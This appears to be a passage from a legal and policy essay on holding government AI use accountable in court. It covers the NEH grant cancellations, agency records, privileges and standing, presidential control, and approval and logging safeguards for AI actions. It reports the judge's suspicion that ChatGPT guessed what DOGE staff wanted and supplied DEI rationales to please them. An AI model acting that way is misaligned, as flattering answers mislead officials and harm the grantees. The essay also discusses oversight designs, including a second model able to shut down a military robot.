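Judges normally decide these cases on the administrative record, the file of materials behind the decision. That file must contain everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly," according to *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in Manhattan who decided the grants case. Courts have only begun to apply this test to AI, so most of the answers in this table are predictions.

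| AI material | Does it belong in the record? | What an agency might argue |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that set the test for a decision | Yes | It was only an intermediate step |
| An answer that an official relied on | Yes | The official reached the same view independently |
| An answer that an official read and rejected | Probably | It was private brainstorming |
| System prompt and settings | Probably, if they affected the result | The official who decided never saw them |
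| Name and version of the model | Probably | It is a tool, like a calculator |
| Model weights | Rarely | They are the vendor's trade secret |

The system prompt is the most important uncertain case. If it included an instruction to treat protest organizers as a higher risk, that instruction was a criterion for the decision, just like a line in a staff manual. An official who adopted the model's ranking considered the criterion indirectly, even without reading it. The model's version matters because an expert may need it to rerun the prompt.

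An agency may have deleted some of this material lawfully before anyone sued. Once it expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant evidence, but people who don't know that AI was involved may not sue for months.

### When judges look beyond the agency's file

The agency compiles the record itself, and courts presume it did so honestly. Plaintiffs in APA cases usually get no discovery, so they can't demand more documents or question officials under oath. There are two main exceptions. A judge can order the agency to complete the record if it left out something its decision-makers considered, and can allow discovery after a strong showing of bad faith.

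The Supreme Court applied the second exception in a 2019 case about the Commerce Department's plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The department said it needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence showed that this reason was contrived. The court said the trial judge had ordered discovery too early, though documents the government later added to the record justified the order. Plaintiffs may therefore need some evidence that an agency's stated reason is false before they can get discovery.

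In a case about AI, that first evidence might be hundreds of identically worded letters, or a classification so strange that no expert would have made it. The humanities case had both, although the strange classifications emerged only later.

### How two appointees ended 1,400 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds scholarship, museums and archives. Outside experts review each application, staff make recommendations, and a council that includes 26 private citizens advises the chair, who decides. The agency rarely ends a grant early. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cases.

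Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting office, first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March 2025. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. NEH staff had already rated Biden-era grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that Trump had opposed in executive orders. Fox had also made his own list by searching for words such as "tribal," "gay" and "melting pot," with categories that included "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants."

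Fox then turned to grants that the staff had rated as unrelated to those subjects. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes." or "No." and to explain the answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

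ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and an edition of ancient Roman laws. It also answered yes for a project to digitize old Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what the two men wanted and supplied reasons to please them. That is a guess, but the words "relate at all" set a very low bar. An expert could test it by giving the same model the same descriptions with a neutral question, if the vendor hadn't retired that version.

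Fox copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel, under the heading "DEI Rationale." The acting chair, Michael McDonald, didn't know the answers came from ChatGPT. On 1 April he objected to canceling projects whose rationale showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff typed McDonald's name at the bottom of the termination letters and sent them from addresses outside the agency. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

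The case shows that a required signature is a weak safeguard if someone else can type it. The two men also ended grants simply because the previous administration had awarded them, so ChatGPT did not cause the cancellations. But it gave them more than a thousand written reasons without requiring anyone who knew the subjects to read an application. A historian on the council would probably have questioned why a Dutch colonial house counted as DEI.

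### How the prompt came to light

The standard termination letter cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but did not mention ChatGPT. Scholarly associations, writers and other grantees sued in May 2025. In July the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) put the cancellations on hold because it thought they probably violated the First Amendment and the APA. At that point the court had no evidence about the use of ChatGPT.

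The government had offered 27 documents as the complete record, but none explained how the grants were chosen. On 18 December, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and that she couldn't review the decision without the rest. Four days later, McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ordered a search of the files of everyone who had contributed to the decision at NEH, DOGE and other agencies, including texts on "any messaging application whatsoever." She also ordered Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson to testify under oath, and said she would not extend the deadlines.

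The government produced about 3,700 more documents on 16 January 2026. These documents and the testimony revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. The American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, credits the depositions and records with showing what DOGE's staff had done (*Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit*, 2026). The evidence depended partly on luck, because a spreadsheet happened to preserve ChatGPT's answers. If Fox had read them on a screen and typed only a list of grant numbers, the plaintiffs might have had to rely on his memory.

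### What the court held

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalizing grantees for their viewpoints and perceived association with the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and similar traits to choose which grants to cancel. Finally, Congress had not authorized DOGE to end the grants.

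The government tried to distance its staff from ChatGPT's classifications. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument." DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and the government couldn't name a case where Fox had disagreed with a rationale and spared the grant. This reasoning is probably the most useful part of the ruling for future AI cases, because under it, officials can't blame a model for a test they set themselves.

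McMahon left open whether the screening was arbitrary under the APA, because the plaintiffs could get the same remedy on the other grounds and because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear APA claims about canceled grants. The APA mattered mainly because it forced the government to complete its file.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her decision doesn't bind other judges, and the appeals court could reverse it.

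### Houston's teachers and the Dutch fraud system

People challenged secret government algorithms well before ChatGPT. Houston's school district used software from the private company SAS to score teachers by their students' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so the teachers couldn't check their scores. The district also said that correcting one teacher's score would require rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's.

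In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take their constitutional due process claim to trial. The two sides settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from many public bodies, including tax and benefit records, to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government wouldn't reveal how the system calculated risk. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because the system was too opaque to satisfy the European right to private life.

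In both cases, people could challenge an algorithm without proving that its results were wrong. The Houston teachers could sue because their jobs were at stake, whereas Dutch law let civil society groups sue in the public interest. The Dutch approach would suit the protest organizers better, because a group could challenge the merger of tax and immigration data before anyone knew whose names were on the list.

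### Twenty million chat logs

A copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI weakens any argument by agencies that AI logs are too large or too private to hand over. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. That duty mostly ended that September.

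Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized logs. She refused to reconsider, finding the logs relevant and the privacy safeguards adequate, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected OpenAI's offer to search for conversations involving the publishers' work instead, and that Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

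The logs contain both prompts and answers. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of them in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample is at most about 0.2% of the total. A lawsuit about one official's instructions would usually need far fewer logs.

The comparison has limits. As a private company, OpenAI couldn't claim that its logs were state secrets. Removing users' names protected their privacy and left the logs useful to the publishers, but in a case about government AI, the official's name may be the most important fact. A court also can't order a vendor to produce records that the vendor never stored.

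### Deliberation and state secrets

An agency can withhold some prompts under the deliberative-process privilege, the same protection for advice and drafts that it can claim against Congress. The privilege shouldn't cover an AI answer that the agency adopted as the reason for its decision, and a judge can override the privilege if the plaintiffs need the evidence enough.

In the grants case, the government withheld 96 disputed documents under this privilege and the one for legal advice. McMahon (2026), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ordered it to produce all of them. Many of the emails that the government called legal advice did not include a lawyer, and she found that officials had used them to coordinate the cancellations, not to plan a legal strategy.

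In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that agencies normally don't have to list the deliberative documents they leave out of the administrative record. If an agency sued there treats its AI prompts as deliberative, the plaintiffs may never learn that the prompts exist.

The state secrets privilege is harder to overcome. The head of a department must claim it personally, and the judge decides whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to endanger national security. If it could, the court excludes the evidence no matter how much the plaintiffs need it, and may have to dismiss the whole case. In the leading case, decided in 1953, the Air Force refused to give three widows its report on a plane crash, citing secret equipment on board, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance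 failures and revealed little about the equipment.

Judges should read AI records in private before they accept a claim that the records are state secrets. A tamper-evident log would make this review easier. Congress would need to require the review explicitly. In 2022, in a lawsuit by Muslims in California over an FBI informant in their mosques, the Supreme Court ruled that a law letting judges privately examine evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance did not displace the state secrets privilege.

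### People who don't know they are on a list

Standing is a bigger obstacle for people whom an agency watches in secret. In 1972 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilian protesters, because the plaintiffs' fear of being watched was not enough of an injury. In 2013 it dismissed a challenge to Section 702 surveillance, because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who sued couldn't show that the government would intercept their messages.

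Even people who find their names on a list may not be able to sue. In a 2021 case, a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to another business could claim damages. By the same logic, the government might argue that an AI system's secret label for an organizer harms nobody until an official uses it.

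Leaks have sometimes given people the evidence they needed to challenge the government in court. After Edward Snowden disclosed a secret order for Verizon's phone records, the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could show that the government had collected its data. In 2015 an appeals court held that the collection program went beyond what Congress had authorized. But people shouldn't have to rely on illegal leaks to get a court to review what the government has done.

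The organizers would learn about the list if prosecutors charged them with tax offenses. They could then claim that the government had chosen them because of the protest. But to get documents about that choice, they would first need some evidence that prosecutors had spared similar people who didn't protest, and that evidence might exist only in the AI log.

Congress could require an agency to notify people within a fixed time after its AI has singled them out for investigation. Notice would not give everyone standing to sue, but people who had lost a benefit or faced a penalty could connect it to the AI system. Notice can also warn real criminals, so the law could let the agency delay it, but only with a judge's permission. That requirement would prevent the agency from keeping every list of flagged people secret indefinitely.

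### The president's own instructions

The Supreme Court ruled in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the APA does not cover the president, who isn't an "agency" under the act. Massachusetts had sued after losing a House seat because of how the government counted federal employees overseas. The Court also ruled that the Commerce Department's census report wasn't final agency action, and so couldn't be reviewed under the act, because the president had the final say on the figures.

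Plaintiffs can still argue that the president has violated the Constitution, and they normally sue the official who carries out the order. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, their owners sued his commerce secretary and won. If an AI agent carries out the order instead, there could be no such official to sue. Plaintiffs can probably sue the head of the agency if an ordinary agency runs the AI, but if the White House runs it, the APA may not apply, because courts generally don't treat the Executive Office of the President as an agency.

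DOGE belongs to that office, and the government has been inconsistent about its status. In a ruling that McMahon quotes, one judge described DOGE as "not an agency when it is burdensome but an agency when it is convenient." McMahon avoided the question of its status by asking whether DOGE had acted beyond any power Congress gave it. Courts rarely accept such claims, which require a plain violation of the law. This one succeeded because Congress had given DOGE no power over the grants. Such a claim would be harder to win against a president who told an agency to misuse a power it does have.

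Congress could require a named agency official to authorize every high-stakes instruction to government AI, including those from the president. Plaintiffs would then have someone to sue, and the official would have a reason to check whether the instruction was legal.

### War and intelligence

Courts rarely review military or intelligence uses of AI after the fact, even though judges approve some surveillance in advance. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war" from judicial review, and this exclusion covers most targeting in a conflict such as the one with Iran. Judges also treat many decisions to use force as political questions that they have no authority to answer.

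Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist, encountered two of the other barriers when he sued the United States. He said he had narrowly escaped five airstrikes in Syria in 2016, and he believed the government had put him on a kill list. In 2018 a judge allowed part of his case to continue. The government then claimed the state secrets privilege, and the judge dismissed the case. In 2021 an appeals court ruled that he lacked standing in any event, because he hadn't plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him. A targeting log could have settled that question, but he had no way to get one.

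### What a ruling can change

McMahon's final ruling came 13 months after the cancellations. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow in Chicago, had lost a fellowship that depended on a $30,000 grant. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor in Pennsylvania, said NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job for a project whose funding was then cancelled. Withdrawing the notices can release the money but can't restore the time they lost. A similar delay would be worse for someone in immigration detention.

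The earlier July 2025 order did more to limit the damage, because it stopped the government from spending the money on something else. Judges can act even faster when a decision is clearly about to cause irreversible harm, but the plaintiffs have to know about the decision in time.

After the grants case, a careful agency lawyer would tell staff to keep a proper file for every decision that relies on AI, with the prompt, the information the model received, its answer, the version and settings, and any changes a person made. A cynical lawyer could tell them to keep no records, but Congress could discourage this by requiring courts to set aside any AI-assisted decision against a person if the agency can't produce that file.

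## What distributed control costs the executive

Most of these safeguards take time, secrecy or control away from the executive. A second signature delays an order, a log lets more people see and leak it, and an independent approver may block something that voters elected a president to do. Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70* (1788), a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution, is still the best-known argument against such arrangements. The Supreme Court relied on it in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) to expand the president's power to dismiss officials.

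### Hamilton's case for one executive

Hamilton argued that a weak executive governs badly, however good the constitution looks in theory. A strong one needs what he called energy, which comes from unity, a secure term, adequate support and sufficient powers. By unity he meant having one person in charge. He wrote that one person generally acts with more decision, activity, secrecy and dispatch than several, and that adding people reduces all four.

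A country can destroy the unity of its executive by dividing power between two equals, as Rome did with its consuls, or by requiring one executive to get a council's consent. Multi-party authorization resembles the council. Hamilton accepted slowness in a legislature, where disagreement often improves a law and has to end once the law passes. He thought disagreement in the executive could hamper a measure from start to finish. He also noticed that people who disapproved of a measure when consulted tend to treat further opposition as a point of honor. An approver who has refused in writing may well do the same.

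Hamilton's most serious objection was that shared power "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility." When New York made bad appointments, the governor blamed the council that had to agree to them, and the council blamed the governor's nominations, so voters couldn't tell whom to punish. Hamilton also didn't think a council would prevent abuse. He argued that the proposed six to twelve members could easily conspire, and that together they would have more influence than one ambitious person.

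The argument about conspiracy applies less strongly to AI safeguards than to a governing council, because an approver who can only refuse adds nothing to the power of the official making the request. If three approvers collude with that official, the approval rule is useless, but the official can do no more than before the rule existed.

### Delay, leaks and blocked policies

Requiring a second approver delays lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. Suppose an agency's AI system detects a fraud ring on a Friday afternoon, and an official wants to freeze the payments. If the second approver has gone home, the money may be abroad by Monday. A rule that covers thousands of routine actions could do more harm in total than one that occasionally slows a crisis decision, although Hamilton worried most about war and other emergencies.

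The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can read an instruction. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five readers and about 40% with 50. These figures are illustrative, but the growing risk is a reason to show each approver a single request rather than the whole log.

An approver can also use a safeguard to block a policy. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* describes the federal bureaucracy as slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire, and says voters agreed with the president on this. If a president wins an election on a promise of stricter immigration enforcement, a career official who dislikes that policy shouldn't be able to stop it by withholding a signature.

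The rule can reduce this burden on the executive by limiting the grounds for refusal. An approver could refuse only because the action is illegal, the requester lacks authority, or the evidence doesn't support the request, and would have to say which. Thinking the policy too harsh would not be enough. The approver could then refuse an order to list protest organizers for tax enforcement, but not an order to speed up ordinary tax audits.

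Some cases remain difficult even if approvers may refuse an order only on legal grounds. The lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) describes a hypothetical president who orders an AI system to find everyone who has overstayed a visa and start enforcement against them. Each action might be lawful. But Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would enforce them selectively, so full enforcement would punish people more than Congress intended. An approver who may consider only legality would have to sign, and Congress would have to decide whether to change the penalties.

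### Who answers for an approved order

James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788) is the usual source for the view opposite to Hamilton's. Madison wrote that voters are the main control on a government, but that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions." He wanted officials to have both the means and a personal motive to resist when others overreach. He was writing mostly about Congress, the president and the courts, but he noted that governments also arrange subordinate offices so that each can check another.

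Madison's conditions are useful for choosing approvers. Members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of another, and shouldn't depend on them for pay. Approvers' personal motives are easier to overlook. An approver who risks a career by refusing but nothing by signing will usually sign. The law could change that by making approvers answerable for what they approve and protecting them when they refuse in good faith.

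The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Madison also wrote that a weak executive might need strengthening. According to the Supreme Court, he argued in the First Congress in 1789 that the president must be able to remove officials so that even the lowest would depend on the president, and the president on the community.

Signed approvals partly address Hamilton's objection that shared power hides who is to blame. New York's governor and council could blame each other for an appointment because outsiders couldn't tell who had pushed for it. With a tamper-evident log, an investigator can see who made a request, who approved it and what each approver saw. An official who blames a failure on an approver's objection has to show where the log records it.

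The log doesn't determine how much blame each signer deserves. One official should therefore be responsible for the decision, and each approver should be responsible for one question. A lawyer could certify that the action is legal, and the official in charge of a database could certify that the request needs the data. If the list of organizers turned out to be illegal, the requester would be responsible for ordering it and the lawyer for advising that it was legal.

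Secrecy creates a second gap, because Hamilton relied on public opinion to restrain a president, and the public can't read a classified log. For secret uses of AI, signatures help only if an inspector general, a court or a congressional committee reads them.

### Procedure, politics and control of the bureaucracy

In his 2019 article *The Procedure Fetish*, the law professor Nicholas Bagley argued that American lawyers rely too much on procedure to make government legitimate. Agencies spend years on consultations, written justifications and lawsuits, and the groups with the most lawyers often benefit. Delay also favors those who prefer the status quo. By this argument, requiring two approvals whenever an AI system accessed a personal record might delay benefit payments considerably while doing little to stop a corrupt official.

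The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that Congress and the courts can't keep up with a modern executive, especially in a crisis, and that legal limits no longer constrain presidents much. They thought elections and public opinion still do. A president who needs the public's trust can also accept limits voluntarily, for example by appointing people from the other party.

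Rozenshtein thinks AI changes the balance these arguments assume. The federal government has nearly 3 million employees, and no president can read their memos or know what most of them are doing. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and "nothing will happen." Rozenshtein argues that this practical difficulty has limited presidents more than the Constitution has.

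An AI model could help a president control decisions that no president has time to think about. Developers could train it on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every government memo against the president's predicted wishes. It could also produce a presidential position on wetland permits or organic labels. Some of the monitoring has already begun. According to Rozenshtein, DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model in 2025 to classify employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation.

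Rozenshtein concludes that bureaucratic friction may be worth keeping. It includes expert dissent and professional independence, though people who want the president to have complete control of the executive branch usually treat it as a defect. He still expects government AI to make services faster and less biased. He is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies, because a president could veto most of them, interpret them narrowly or avoid them by classifying a system.

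Bagley's criticism is persuasive for ordinary uses of AI, which are nearly all uses. It is weaker for a short list of high-stakes actions, where delay would do much less harm than an official could. Posner and Vermeule's faith in political checks is harder to apply to AI, because voters can't punish a president for an instruction they never hear about, and an official with an obedient AI system needs fewer allies who might object. Their point about voluntary limits is more useful, since a president who wants the public to accept government AI has a reason to let outsiders check it.

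It is also unclear how much more control would help presidents govern. In *Slaughter's Silence*, Bednar (2026) reads the research as showing that a president's success depends more on agencies' capacity than on control over them, and that appointees decide better when staff can speak candidly. In a recent survey he cites, 22.5% of federal employees were confident that they could report a suspected violation without retaliation, while in a 2024 survey, 72% said they could do so without fear of reprisal. The wording differed, but if even half of the apparent drop is real, a rule that depends on an employee's willingness to refuse is weaker than it was two years ago.

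Law-following AI could also hinder an executive who needs to take legally doubtful action in an emergency. Early in the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and spent money Congress had not authorized. The Supreme Court later upheld the blockade, but a model trained to refuse anything legally doubtful might have refused to help with any of these actions. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the host pointed out that American independence was illegal. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, conceded that even a nuanced attempt to bind AI to the law might lock in too much. That is another reason for such a model to send doubtful cases to people rather than refuse them.

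### The fear of falling behind rivals

Supporters of rapid adoption add that China won't wait while a second American official signs off. Forethought shares this concern and prefers safeguards that don't significantly reduce what government AI can do. Rozenshtein warns that competition with China could become a permanent emergency, which presidents could cite whenever Congress asked for time or information.

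A safeguard's effect depends largely on which activity it slows. Lengthy testing and purchasing rules can delay a new system for everyone who would use it, so they could affect a military rivalry. Requiring two approvals before an agency merges tax and immigration records doesn't affect how quickly the navy gets better drones. Most safeguards against the government misusing AI at home are like the approval requirement, so competition with China is a poor argument against them.

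Some safeguards against misuse by officials also protect against foreign rivals. A spy who takes over one official's account can't launch an action that needs three officials' approval, and a log that reveals tampering by an official will also reveal tampering by the spy. Distributed control is a military disadvantage when an enemy moves faster than officials can approve a response, but such situations account for a small part of governments' use of AI.

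### What Congress can't do itself

The Constitution prevents Congress from solving the problem by approving individual actions. The attorney general had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. A statute let either chamber of Congress reverse such decisions, and the House reversed this one. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down that power because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A law that let a committee veto an AI system's proposed strikes would be unconstitutional for the same reason.

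Congress also can't use its own auditors as approvers. A 1985 budget law required the comptroller general, who heads GAO, to calculate spending cuts that the president then had to order. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove can't execute the law. GAO can therefore read an AI log but can't give one of the approvals that an action requires. The Court drew this distinction again in *Slaughter*, noting that investigative and informative powers may simply help Congress legislate.

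Congress can legally slow an action down by requiring an agency to report a plan and wait, say, 30 days before carrying it out. Members can use that time to pass a law blocking the plan, though the president can veto it. This waiting period would suit a new kind of autonomous weapon or a plan to combine several agencies' databases, but it's too slow for individual decisions.

### Defying a statute and controlling secrets

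If Congress required two approvals, a president might ignore the law. The main test of whether that is lawful comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the case about Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. In that last case, the president wins only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone.

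A president who bypassed the second approver would be in the weakest legal position if a clear statute required that approval. A president who ordered officials to open tax files on protest organizers would have very little to rely on, since Congress writes the tax and privacy laws. A president who ordered a strike during a war could claim exclusive authority as commander in chief, but Congress could reply that the Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces and decide what to fund. The result is hard to predict, especially because courts often avoid such disputes.

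Classified systems raise a separate problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a man who had lost his job at a submarine base wanted a board to review the Navy's refusal to give him a security clearance. The Supreme Court ruled against him and said that the president's authority over national security information comes primarily from the Constitution. Executive branch lawyers often read that as giving the president broad power to decide who sees secrets. Others point out that the Court was interpreting a statute and acknowledged that Congress might specifically provide otherwise.

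*Egan* matters because a co-approver, an auditor or a court's technical adviser may need a clearance to do the job, and an administration that couldn't dismiss one of them might be able to revoke the clearance instead. Congress should name the offices that have access to AI logs and require a qualified replacement to take over before a revocation takes effect, except where there is evidence of spying. A president might still challenge such a law, but vague access rights would be easier to defeat.

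### Whether a co-approver can be independent

President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 without giving the cause that the law required. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had let Congress protect such commissioners from dismissal without cause. The Court held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises that power at will. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Hamilton at length on secrecy, speed and blame.

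A new board of AI approvers whom the president could remove only for misconduct would therefore probably be unconstitutional if it could block executive actions. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court left the Federal Reserve's removal protections in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) attributes the exception to the Fed's "distinct historical tradition," which an AI board would lack.

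Lower officials may still have protection from removal. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the removal of inferior officers, who have significant authority but work under a more senior officer. The Court didn't mention *Perkins* in *Slaughter*. Bednar thinks *Slaughter* is best read as covering only the most senior officials, but its repeated references to the president's "subordinates" let the administration argue that it covers others too.

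In February 2025, the administration dismissed Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency. A district court, the first to consider whether *Perkins* still applies, held that it does and that Congress could protect her from dismissal (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, 2026). The administration still claims the power to dismiss such officers at will, so the Supreme Court may have to decide.

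Baker and colleagues defend the protection by arguing that a senior officer can always override an inferior one, which leaves the president in control. This power to override makes a protected approver lawful but also limits the approver's independence. If a protected lawyer in the tax agency refuses to approve the list of organizers, the agency head can approve it anyway. The rule should require the agency head to do so personally and to send written reasons to the inspector general and Congress. Hamilton might have liked this arrangement, since it makes one person clearly accountable for the decision.

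Protection from dismissal may also come too late. Most employees must first appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now remove at will. According to Baker and colleagues, the board has held that it can't hear a case if the agency can call the employee an inferior officer and the president claims constitutional power to dismiss them. A lawyer fired for refusing a request might be reinstated years after her replacement has approved it. Congress could at least limit who may replace an approver at short notice, as it did for inspectors general.

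When an agency head makes the request, *Slaughter* doesn't rule out requiring a second approver from another agency, because the president can dismiss both people. When the president makes the request, the only checks the ruling leaves are a judge, where a warrant is suitable, and records that outsiders can read.

Critics think the Court paid too little attention to how much power it was concentrating in the presidency. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) points to a concurring opinion in which Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that the president can now effectively use the broad powers Congress gave to independent agencies. AI makes his warning more important because, beyond replacing commissioners, a president could use a shared AI system to apply the president's wishes to every decision their staff make.

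### The safeguards by legal risk

Congress keeps wide power over agency procedure, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. If a president dismissed members who opposed an AI system, the commission might then be unable to approve it. But a president could also use dismissals to stop the commission from acting at all.

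| Safeguard | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, logging and retention rules for agencies | Low | Congress has long set procedures for agencies |
| A judge's warrant to search for a named person at home | Low | Judges have always issued warrants |
| Two approvers in different agencies, both removable by the president | Low for domestic uses | The president keeps control of both |
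| A protected lower official whom the agency head can override | Moderate | It depends on whether *Perkins* survives |
| Outside access to classified logs | Moderate | The executive can cite *Egan* |
| A second approver for the president's wartime orders | High | The president can claim exclusive military power |
| An approver whom the president can't remove or override | Very high | *Slaughter* |
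| Approval of individual actions by Congress or GAO | Almost certainly unlawful | *Chadha* and *Bowsher* |

The safeguards that constrain a president most directly carry the most legal risk. Those near the top of the table work better against an agency official than against a president, but Congress can enact them without waiting for the Court to change its position, and they create evidence even when the president gives the order.

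### Approval before or review after

Review after the fact avoids the delay of prior approval but can't undo every harm. The choice between them therefore depends on how much of the damage would be irreversible and how much harm the delay would cause.

Suppose one request in 200 is abusive, each abuse does $5 million of harm, and reviewers catch 80% of abuses whether they look before or after. Prior approval prevents an average of $20,000 of harm per request (0.005 × 0.8 × $5 million). If later review can undo only 40% of the harm it catches, it reverses an average of $8,000 per request. Prior approval is better if the delay and any mistaken refusals cost less than the difference, $12,000 per request. Waiting three days to open a tax file probably costs far less than that, but a three-minute delay in stopping a missile could lead to the loss of a ship and its crew. Money is a crude measure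 of harms such as wrongful arrest, but the comparison shows why one rule can't suit both cases.

Agencies should sort actions by what they do to people and by how long they can wait.

| Action | What waiting costs | Can reviewers undo a mistake? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a file or drafting a letter | Little each time, but a lot in total | Usually | A record and random checks |
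| Freezing a suspicious payment | Possibly the money | Mostly | One person acts, and another reviews it within a day |
| Opening enforcement files on a political group | Little | Only partly | Two approvals first, and a judge's for merged records |
| Changing an electoral roll | Little, except near a deadline | Perhaps not before the vote | Two approvals first, one from another body |
| A planned military strike | Usually hours | No | Two approvals first |
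| Shooting down an incoming missile | Lives, within seconds or minutes | No | Limits set in advance, then a full record and review |

Most of what officials ask AI systems to do belongs in the first row, so it needs no prior approval. This answers much of Bagley's criticism.

Officials will try to move actions into the faster categories. Emergency action with later review therefore needs a penalty for misuse. Britain and the European Union take this approach to urgent warrants. If a reviewer finds that there was no emergency, the system should reverse whatever it can and suspend the official's access to the emergency route. The reviewer should also decide whether the emergency justified the whole action, because an official who urgently needs to freeze one payment may be tempted to freeze 4,000.

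### Deadlines and expiry dates

An approver who never answers can block a policy without giving a reason, so each request needs a deadline. If the deadline passes without an answer, silence could count as approval for a reversible action, but a request for an irreversible one should go to another approver. If silence counted as approval there too, an official could get a strike approved by sending the request while the approver was asleep. Deadlines of a few hours for planned military action and two working days for enforcement files would remove most of the uncertainty that executives complain about.

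Expiry dates help because permissions granted in an emergency tend to outlast it. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force in the United States, and imagines an AI surveillance system that stays on long after the cyberattack that justified it. He suggests that emergency declarations should lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed.

After *Chadha*, an expiry date is one of the few ways Congress can keep control of an emergency power. Congress originally gave itself the right to end a national emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. The Court's reasoning made that unlawful, so Congress must now pass a law, which the president can veto. If a permission ends automatically unless Congress extends it, the president needs a majority in both chambers to keep it, and Congress can let it end without the two-thirds vote needed to override a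 veto.

The permission should expire in the software as well as on paper, so that the agent's credentials stop working on the day it ends.

### Actions that can't wait

Missile defense can't wait for approval, so it has to rely on limits that officers set in advance. A second AI system could enforce those limits without much delay. Davidson suggests on AXRP that one company's model could control a military robot and another's could shut it down. In missile defense, a mistaken shutdown could be as deadly as a mistaken shot, so the second model should block only shots that clearly break the limits.

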